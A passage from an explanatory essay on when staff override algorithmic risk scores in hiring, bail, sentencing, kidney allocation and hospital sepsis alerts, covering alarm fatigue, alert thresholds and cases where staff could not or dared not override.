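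A second comparison tests the exceptions more directly, using applicants whom recruiters passed over for someone with a lower rating but who were hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although this estimate is too noisy to rely on. The gap was clearer when recruiters had chosen reds, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The comparison covers only passed-over applicants who were still available and eventually hired, and they may have been unusually keen on the job. But if recruiters had been spotting hidden talent, the people they chose would probably not have left sooner.

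At the six firms whose data included output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that more exceptions brought in more productive workers. Output matters here because the recruiters may have wanted something other than long service.

Similar findings exist in medicine. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues, which found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. The reason might be expertise, since doctors have every reason to get their own treatment right, but it might equally be overconfidence. We can't tell from lower adherence alone whether these patients did better.

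### Race and age in staff departures

Discretion can reduce discrimination or add to it, depending on the place. Lee and colleagues summarise two studies that found opposite effects. In Kentucky, a reform made the risk score the basis for a recommended bail decision. Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher terms for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues found that the difference between Black and white children in the rate of investigation would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% after call workers made their decisions.

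Neither gap shows by itself whether decisions became more accurate. By investigating fewer Black families, the county may have spared them needless intrusion or missed children in danger. The Kentucky result is harder to defend because it compares defendants who had similar scores and records. Judges might still have known relevant facts that neither contained, but those facts would explain the gap only if they were consistently less favorable to Black defendants.

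In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the more accurate bail judges were also fairer. In a survey, the judges who did worse than the algorithm placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones emphasised mental health, substance abuse and money, which a judge can do something about. The better judges more often released people on condition that they had treatment or counselling, and less often demanded cash bail.

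Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, as the designers intended, but were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more often, so these overrides look like mistakes if the only aim is to predict reoffending. But a sentencing judge, unlike a bail judge, may consider more than risk, and many people regard youth as a reason for mercy. The promised gains in public safety did not appear, and judges used the scores less over time. Whether that was a failure depends on whether Virginia wanted its judges to minimise reoffending or to pass just sentences.

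### What staff learn and what they are trying to achieve

People can improve their judgement only if they find out when it was wrong, and people who use risk scores often don't. A bail judge hears when someone she released is rearrested, but she never learns which of the people she jailed would have caused no trouble. The recruiters in Hoffman's study were unlikely to supervise the workers they had hired. A nurse who withholds treatment may be off shift before anyone knows whether the patient had sepsis, and a patient who recovers after needless antibiotics can seem to have been helped by them.

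None of these studies varied the feedback that people received, so its effect on overrides is still only a plausible guess. The merchants worked in a business that measures sales constantly, yet their overrides lost money on mature products, which is a reason not to expect too much from feedback. The workers in Allegheny could check the score against the records while the case was open, without waiting for an outcome. A nurse answering an alert may likewise find it more useful to have something to check it against immediately than to get a report next month.

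An override can also look like an error because the person making it wants something that the score doesn't predict. Hart was trying to keep fluid out of a patient's lungs, and the alert was about sepsis. A study that classified nurses' overrides by whether the patient turned out to have sepsis might have counted his as an error, even if his patient did well. The same objection applies to any figure based on comparing people's decisions with the score's target. It is weakest for the bail study, because that was the only target judges had under the law, and the results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed hearings, new arrests and violent offences.

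Sometimes the other goal is self-protection. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. The defendants hadn't changed, so the judges must have made many of these decisions with voters in mind. Misconduct hardly changed. If a hospital put its nurses under similar scrutiny, they might override scores less often without improving patients' health.

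In a later paper, Albright found a related effect by comparing bail cases where judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases where they didn't. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake, because a judge whose released defendant reoffends can point to the algorithm. If so, judges without a recommendation had been detaining people partly to protect themselves, and some overrides that look cautious may have been made for the same reason. In the city Angelova studied, the officers who prepared the reports could also suggest overriding the algorithm, and did so in about 8% of cases, almost always towards detention.

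### Who should pick the exceptions

Laboratory studies suggest that the result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people had been better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI had been better. The merchants fit this pattern if they did know more than the software about new products. In a hospital, whether the nurse or the AI is the better judge can change from one patient to the next, and an average over all patients doesn't show which ones the nurse judges better.

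An admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some support to the idea that experts ignore a score when it is unreliable. The experiment included 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 season. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different past data. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly selected which model's score the admissions officer saw. This was an ethical way to show officers a more or less favorable score, since neither model was known to be worse.

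Applicants whose officers saw the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to get in, even when the models disagreed widely. So the arbitrary choice of model did not decide who got a place. But the result would have been the same if officers had never looked at the scores, so the experiment can't show whether they used good judgement or ignored the scores. Officers also had no rule for acting on the score, and it predicted whether the university would admit someone, which they were already judging from the file. Staff would have more reason to pay attention to a score that predicts, hours in advance, something they can't see for themselves.

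Resisting a score in this way prevents its benefits as well as its errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that override rates are high, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help. The tools are also mediocre at prediction. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools had a 64% to 73% chance of ranking a person who went on to offend or miss court above one who didn't.

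A newer approach has the software, rather than staff, choose the exceptions. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, apply it to kidneys from dead donors in the United States. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients on a waiting list in a fixed order, but nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate during the search. A coordinator can skip ahead to place a kidney quickly, but this bypasses patients with higher priority.

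The model estimates the probability *p* that someone among the first 100 offers would accept the kidney. Skipping ahead unnecessarily carries a penalty of β, and keeping to the order when no one among those 100 would accept carries a penalty of 1. Keeping to the order is then best when *p* is at least 1/(1 + β). This is the sepsis rule with β in place of *b* and 1 in place of *c*. The researchers set β at 0.5, so losing a kidney counts as twice as bad as skipping ahead unnecessarily, and the cut-off is two-thirds.

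The system acts only when its estimated probability range for a kidney falls entirely on one side of the cut-off. For example, it keeps to the order if the range is 70% to 80%, but refers the case for review if the range is 60% to 75%, because that range includes the cut-off. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it decided 93.5% of cases and referred the other 6.5%.

This saves experts a lot of time, and it sends people the cases near the cut-off, where even weak extra evidence can change the right answer. But Pollack and colleagues used a more complex model in place of human reviewers, so nobody yet knows whether people would decide those cases well. The system also can't refer a case because of a fact missing from its data. Suppose a surgeon notices kidney damage that nobody has recorded. The software may still make a high-confidence prediction about that kidney, as the formula did about the professor,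 and not refer the case. The surgeon would then need the authority to intervene without a referral.

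## Alarm fatigue: why staff stop responding

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly or less often after many needless alerts. Many hospital alerts are ignored because the staff who receive them have stopped paying attention. This differs from an override, where the clinician has at least considered the score.

The American press took up the problem in 2010, after a patient died at a well-known hospital. Monitors had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014).

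In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue in a safety alert as the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals recorded 98 such incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. But investigators can easily attribute an unanswered alarm to fatigue without knowing why nobody answered it.

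### Overload, distrust or good judgement

One possible reason is sensory overload. Alarms become so frequent that they merge into background noise, and a nurse misses a true one without deciding to ignore it. The staff who recalled no alarms in 2010 may have missed them this way.

Another reason is learned distrust. The nurse hears the alarm but discounts it because earlier ones were false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz called this the false-alarm effect in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, people who had been warned of an electric shock that never came reacted with less fear to the next warning. Distrust can also persist after a hospital replaces a poor model with a better one, because staff who no longer check the alerts have no way to discover the improvement.

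The nurse may also be right not to respond. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study in which nurses who went into a child's room after an alarm decided in two-thirds of cases that it needed no further assessment. They said that the child was moving, that someone had just examined the child, or that a parent or the medical team was in the room, all of which are good reasons to doubt a particular alarm. Nurses also said that the child had set off many false alarms before, which could reflect distrust of the alarms or a sound guess that a sensor was loose.

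Whether ignoring an alert shows distrust or good judgement depends on whether the alert is right often enough to justify a response. By the 10% cut-off in the earlier sepsis example, a nurse who ignores an alert that is right 14% of the time is too sceptical, while one who ignores an alert that is right 1% of the time is judging correctly. Both nurses would look the same in a log of response rates, but they need different remedies, because urging staff to be more vigilant would make the second nurse's decisions worse.

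Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms, some of them false. About nine in ten students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so if half were true, they answered about half. Most of the others answered all of them or none.

Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy for a nurse who can't tell the alarms apart. If 14% of alerts are right, answering a random 14% of them would miss most of the true cases. Since every alert looks equally likely to be right, the nurse should check all of them if one is worth checking, and otherwise skip them all. Partial response makes sense only if the nurse knows something that helps to pick out the true alarms, as the nurses in the children's study often did.

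Staff can also distrust alerts without feeling worn down by them. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, said of the ineffective alerts in the electronic record, "We don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there." A hospital that surveyed its staff only about fatigue would miss this distrust.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

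An alerting system affects behaviour even when it issues no alert. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) therefore distinguishes compliance (acting when an alert sounds) from reliance (not acting because the system is silent). Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alerts are correct, and reliance only on how often silence is correct.

The alert threshold affects how reliable both an alert and the absence of one are. In the earlier example, 8% of alerts are true at the lowest threshold, and about one in 390 patients without an alert has sepsis. At the highest threshold, 20% of alerts are true, but about one in 120 patients without an alert has sepsis. Lowering the threshold should therefore make staff less willing to act on alerts and more willing to trust that a patient without one doesn't have sepsis. Designers of air traffic control alerts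 and plant alarms face the same trade-off.

In experiments, false alarms do more harm than this reasoning predicts. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Compliance means responding when the aid sounds an alarm, and reliance means trusting it when it is silent. An aid that missed failures reduced only reliance, while one that gave false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found a similar asymmetry. The share of alarms that were true affected how far people trusted silence, but the reliability of silence did not affect how they responded to alarms.

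A likely explanation is that people form one opinion of the whole system. A nurse who has answered many false sepsis alerts may start checking patients without alerts more closely too, even though false alerts aren't evidence that the system misses patients. The extra checking takes time from other work, but it also protects patients whom the score misses, as hiding the scores from ward staff may do at Kaiser. The size of these effects may not carry over to a ward, where a nurse hears dozens of devices over months or years.

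### What hospitals have measured

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The monitors in 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. Even of the 168 alarms that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

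The hospital's settings caused some of the noise. The manufacturer set the monitors to show a silent message for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, but the hospital changed this to a beep. Drew and colleagues list persistent atrial fibrillation among the conditions that caused excessive alarms. They recommend sounding an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops, since the nurse learns nothing new from further beeps.

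Counting alarms shows what staff are exposed to, but not how they respond. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 children. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. The researchers measured how long the nurse took to reach or look in on a child when a potentially serious alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared that time with the number of needless alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

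| Unit | Needless alarms in previous two hours | Time to answer half of alarms | Time to answer three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

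In intensive care, responses generally slowed. On the ward, nurses answered half the alarms from the children whose monitors sounded most often as quickly as ever, but left a quarter of them for almost an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses sorting alarms than general exhaustion, though the last row covers only 58 alarms. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse who knows that a restless child has a loose sensor may also reasonably wait. A later study by Bonafide and colleagues linked response times to the nurse's hours at work, the number of patients per nurse and the severity of the child's condition, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017).

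The nurses had little help sorting the alarms. The text message sent to their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so they could not tell from it what was wrong. They also needed a physician's order to change a child's alarm limits, so they could not reduce the alarms on their own authority.

More alarms don't always slow responses much. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. The study estimated that another 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the response time for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. If staff had simply been overloaded, their response to serious alarms should have slowed too. However, staff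 who confirmed an alarm may not have looked at the patient.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether clinicians stop responding to alerts because they get too many at once or because they grow used to them. Their data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York and more than 1.2 million reminders in electronic records, about matters such as vaccines and screening tests. If clinicians had grown used to reminders, they should have accepted new ones less often over time, but acceptance of the six new reminders that the researchers could follow did not decline.

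The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference either, but the number of reminders per visit did. With each additional reminder, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so two more would roughly halve the acceptance rate. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

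The finding about repeats may arise partly because declining a reminder makes it reappear. A clinician who accepts a reminder and gives the flu vaccine shouldn't see that reminder again, while one who declines may see it at every visit. Clinicians who often decline would therefore see more repeats even if repetition had no effect on them. Ancker and colleagues also compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. The study's adjustments could only partly account for this.

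### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). The new disease may have made the model less accurate. It also left nurses with less time, and even accurate alerts can disrupt the work of busy staff.

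In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan independently tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from before the pandemic. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert also told staff little, since about 5% of the patients without one developed sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients.

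The model did worse in two Houston emergency departments in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits and tested whether sepsis followed within six hours of an alert. The sensitivity was 14.7% and the positive predictive value 7.6%. Of the patients with alerts, 31% had sepsis at some point in their hospital stay, but in half of those cases the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Physicians may already be treating the patient by then, so even a correct alert can lead them to ignore the next one.

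The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a clinician had already suspected infection. This may explain some of the late alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

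Mirugwe also states that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, citing Edelson and colleagues' comparison of early warning scores. Those scores predict deterioration from any cause, and the Epic Sepsis Model was not among them, so the study is an unlikely source for a count of responses to sepsis alerts. The figure is plausible, since low response rates are common in systems without dedicated staff. But it isn't reliable without knowing which health system it describes and what counted as an acknowledgement, since a nurse may respond by going straight to the bedside and never click the button.

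Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues found that it outperformed the first on every measure at all four health systems they studied. They judged it mainly by discrimination, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Discrimination was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Staff would still have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts from the new version to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the old version.

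Discrimination also depends on whether researchers evaluate each patient or each prediction. Tuttle and colleagues measured 0.86 for the second version when they counted each patient once. For patients with sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignores earlier false alerts. When they judged every prediction separately, discrimination fell to 0.62. The lower figure is closer to what staff experience, because they have to decide about each alert without knowing which patients will turn out to have sepsis.

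### Fewer alarms

The simplest remedy is to make alarms harder to trigger. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* reports that one intensive care unit changed its default settings, and its alarms fell from 64,500 to 49,319 between two measurement periods. Only 24 nurses answered the paper's survey both before and after. Lewandowska and colleagues describe a larger drop, of 30%, at another American hospital, after which 12% fewer staff thought nuisance alarms sounded too often.

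Staff may not notice such reductions because most of the remaining alarms are still false. If a hospital removes a quarter of its alarms at random, a nurse has fewer to answer but no more reason to believe any of them. Raising the threshold of a risk score increases the share of alerts that are true, but only from 14% to 20% in the example of 1,000 patients.

A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent many false alarms if they tend to stop by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Waiting 30 seconds would have silenced nearly all of these, but it would also have delayed every alarm for a baby who really was short of oxygen. The same delay would matter little for a sepsis score that predicts risk hours ahead. It would also prevent few false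 alarms, since a score that updates every 15 minutes doesn't fluctuate from second to second like the reading from a loose sensor.

### Muting repeats

Muting is one possible response to repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each sepsis alert, which substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, a mute of the same length reduced discrimination from 0.62 to 0.53.

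Much of the harm comes from when alerts are muted. In the first two hours of a hospitalisation, 13.6% of the model's predictions were high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Nearly three-quarters of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours, so an eight-hour mute that starts soon after arrival covers much of the period when sepsis is most likely to appear.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because staff would still have received the first alert. Tuttle and colleagues muted patients automatically after that, whether or not anyone had judged the alert to be false. A nurse who examined the patient and kept watching would lose little by not getting another alert, but a patient whose first alert was dismissed in two seconds would lose a second chance to be examined. Ending the mute early if the score rose sharply might protect that patient, but neither team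 tested this.

Staff also need to know that they can mute an alert. At a Pennsylvania teaching hospital with a rule-based sepsis alert from another supplier, 45% of the trainee doctors who knew about the alert didn't know how to suppress it (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026, *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*). Some of the answers on the alert screen would have muted it temporarily, but the screen didn't show which ones.

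### Models that can decline to answer

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, the sepsis model later used in San Diego, which was designed to prevent false alarms. COMPOSER first compares a patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data don't resemble either group closely enough, perhaps because key test results are missing, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

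The researchers set both COMPOSER and a simpler neural network to 80% sensitivity and ran them on records from a hospital that had supplied no training data. COMPOSER gave 86% fewer false alarms in intensive care and 78% fewer in the emergency department, without missing many more patients. For a typical group, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had an "indeterminate" result throughout the period when the model should have flagged them.

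The share of alarms that were true hardly changed, however, rising from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care and from 13.0% to 13.4% in the emergency department. Nurses would hear far fewer alarms but would have almost as much reason to doubt each one, so the method does more to reduce overload than distrust. It may also prevent misplaced reliance on low scores. A patient with few test results can get a low score simply because the model has little data, and labeling the result "indeterminate" lets staff know not to treat it as reassurance. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what staff should do with such a patient, and they tested the method on past records, so no staff received its results while caring for patients.

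### Pop-ups and quiet notices

Many clinicians would prefer alerts that don't interrupt them. In the Pennsylvania survey, 62.5% of the trainees who knew about the sepsis alert complained of excessive alerts and fatigue. Among those who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful, 40% wanted the alert not to interrupt their work, and 31% wanted the tools removed. Only 14% of the hospital's trainees answered the survey, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to reply.

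Doctors may respond to far fewer warnings if hospitals replace pop-up alerts with passive notices. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a model flagged a neurology patient as being at raised risk of a suicide attempt, the doctor received either a pop-up or a passive notice in the patient's record. Doctors decided to screen for suicide risk in 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of visits with a notice.

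An unobtrusive notice may therefore prompt almost nobody to act. But the trial tested the pop-ups under favourable conditions. The model flagged only about 8% of visits, the trial lasted six months, and the doctors were not already receiving many other suicide alerts. Ancker's results suggest that the 42% would fall if the hospital added pop-ups for several other risks to the same visits. The trial also measured whether doctors chose to screen, which doesn't show that patients were safer. In the following month, the records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group.

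A hospital can reasonably conclude that interruptive alerts work and should be used sparingly. Replacing every pop-up with a quiet notice would reduce complaints, but for urgent conditions this might be mainly because staff had stopped responding.

### The risk of missing more cases

A hospital that raises the alert threshold to spare its staff may seem to be putting their comfort first, and the score will miss more patients with sepsis. In the example of 1,000 patients, 18 of the 20 with sepsis trigger an alert at the lowest threshold, but only 12 do at the highest.

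An alert helps a patient only if somebody responds to it. If staff answer 90% of alerts at the highest threshold, they reach about 11 of the patients with sepsis. The table shows how many alerts they would have to answer at each threshold to reach the same number of patients.

| Threshold | Alerts | Share staff must answer to reach 11 patients | Bedside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 61 | 90% | 55 |
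| Middle | 114 | 68% | 77 |
| Lower | 214 | 60% | 128 |

If staff answered only half of the alerts at the lowest threshold, the hospital would catch more sepsis by raising the threshold, and staff would do more than 50 fewer bedside checks. If they answered 80%, the lowest threshold would reach three or four more patients than the higher one, and the objection would stand. The calculation assumes that staff are equally likely to answer true and false alerts. Nurses who can tell them apart would miss fewer true cases when they ignored alerts, which also strengthens the case for a low threshold.

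It is unclear how sharply staff response falls as alerts multiply. The clinicians in Ancker's study accepted far fewer reminders when they received more per visit, but the Swedish staff responded to serious alarms almost as quickly when alarms were more frequent. Van der Sijs and colleagues' review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. A hospital therefore must measure its own staff's response to true alerts to know which threshold finds more patients.

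*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. In some of the projects it covers, teams disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had previously been unable to keep up with them. This left patients worse off than a higher threshold would have, because no reading could trigger an alarm.

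## When staff may override but do not

Unlike staff with alarm fatigue, who ignore a system that may be right, some staff follow a system that is wrong even though the rules let them override it. Some of them never notice the error, and others notice it but go along anyway. The log shows compliance in both cases, which a manager can easily mistake for agreement.

A low override rate is evidence that staff agree with the score only if they can use their right to override it. They must know they have the right, have the time and information to judge the case, have the means to make their decision take effect, and not expect punishment for it. If any one of these conditions is missing, the right is useless. For example, a nurse who knows the rules, has examined the patient and can cancel the order will still hesitate if the hospital disciplined the last nurse who cancelled one.

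### A protocol that staff thought was compulsory

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who described the confusion over the chest-worn sensor, once received an alert that one of her cancer patients had sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she was sure the alert was wrong because the software had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She understood the hospital's rules to require the sepsis protocol for every flagged patient. She would have needed a physician's approval to override it, and she said she could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, which exposed the patient to some risk of infection, and the sepsis test came back negative.

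UC Davis described the same rules differently. It said that protocols such as the blood draw are recommended but not required, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said that nurses do not face discipline for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts may be accurate. Beebe described a duty to act and the hospital said nurses were free not to, but a hospital can have a permissive policy that its ward staff have never heard of. The hospital's reply also doesn't make clear whether "contact the physician" means telling the physician about a decision the nurse has already made or asking for permission to make it.

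The negative test doesn't prove that Beebe should have refused. Leukaemia can cause abnormal blood counts without infection, which is a good reason to doubt an alert, but it also makes patients more vulnerable to infection. A blood test does little harm, so it can be worth doing even when the alert is doubtful. The problem was that she believed the decision wasn't hers to make.

The same article reports a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that has been outspoken about how hospitals use AI. In the survey, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. But the survey recorded what nurses believed, so Beebe might have answered that she wasn't allowed to override,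 while her employer would have said that she was.

Beebe also didn't know what had triggered the alert. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said. Without that information, she couldn't check whether the leukaemia explained the alert.

### Clerks who almost never changed the result

Poland gave its job-centre clerks a clear right to override the software that profiled unemployed people, but they hardly used it. From 2014, the software sorted people into three profiles, using 24 pieces of information from their records and an interview. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third, rated furthest from finding work, qualified for few programmes. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100.

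Agreement is unlikely to explain that figure, because the software would have to be far more accurate than any score described so far. Researchers found that clerks left profiles unchanged because they had little time for each person and worried about how their supervisors would react. Some also thought the computer was more objective than they were. Changing a profile meant extra work and some personal risk, and clerks did not have to justify accepting one.

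The figure may also undercount disagreement. A clerk who wanted a different profile could record an interview answer differently so that the software calculated that profile, and no override would appear in the log.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the ministry had specified the data in a regulation when the constitution required a statute. The ruling was not based on the clerks' lack of independence. The government abolished the scheme the following year.

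### Scores that staff cannot change

Even when a nurse knows the rules, has time to think and reaches a firm decision, that decision may have little effect. Advisory Board (2024) reports another union survey, in which 40% of nurses at facilities that automatically predict patients' outcomes and needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement.

A nurse can leave a score alone and still override it by withholding the treatment. Leaving the score unchanged matters more when other people or other software use it later. Suppose a ward's staffing depends on scores for how ill its patients are, and a nurse finds that one patient is much sicker than the score indicates. The nurse can spend more time with that patient only by taking it from others, since the ward won't get another nurse until the score changes. Adam Hart's refusal had a similar limit, as it apparently bound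 nobody else.

### Targets that punish disagreement

The clearest reported case of pressure to follow an estimate comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that managed care for older Americans after they left hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how many days of rehabilitation each patient would need. Case managers could in principle support a longer stay. But in 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had told them to keep stays within 3% of the software's estimate, and later within 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, STAT reported.

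A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgement, since it amounts to about five hours for a patient with an estimated stay of 20 days. If the company applied the target to a whole caseload, 100 such patients would share 20 extra days, and a manager who supported another week for three of them would exceed it. The manager could compensate only by having other patients leave before their estimated dates.

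UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to decide coverage. It described nH Predict as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both this and STAT's account could be true, because a guide can still determine the outcome if the company judges its staff by how closely they match its predictions. The Home Office's IPIC form made it slower to disagree with the tool, but staff who missed these reported targets could have lost their jobs.

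Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The class action was still advancing through the courts in spring 2026, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a bill on clinical software. Several states have restricted insurers' use of AI. Washington's law, for example, bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny care that needs advance approval (Holland & Knight, 2026).

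### What AI Now learned from nurses

The survey questions for nurses about overriding are a sentence or two long. Wells and Park (2026) give more detail in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and used workshop comments to refine a list of the AI tools a nurse meets in a typical day. They then studied three products closely, one each for scheduling shifts, monitoring patients and writing up their care.

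The report opens with "Susan", a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She has spent a week looking for someone on staff who can override the software that assigns her shifts. A right to object would not help her, because nobody she can reach has the power to act on her objection.

Wells and Park openly take a position, calling the arrival of AI in healthcare "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert" and arguing that it puts workers and patients at significant risk. Focus groups can show how a right to override fails, but not how often. The report also overlaps with other evidence, since it cites the union's 2024 survey and an article in Scientific American, the magazine that reported the Hart case, for its statement that nurses get no guidance about who is responsible for a tool's errors. It leaves out older scores with fixed points, such as the Modified Early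 Warning Score, which can direct nurses' work just as firmly.

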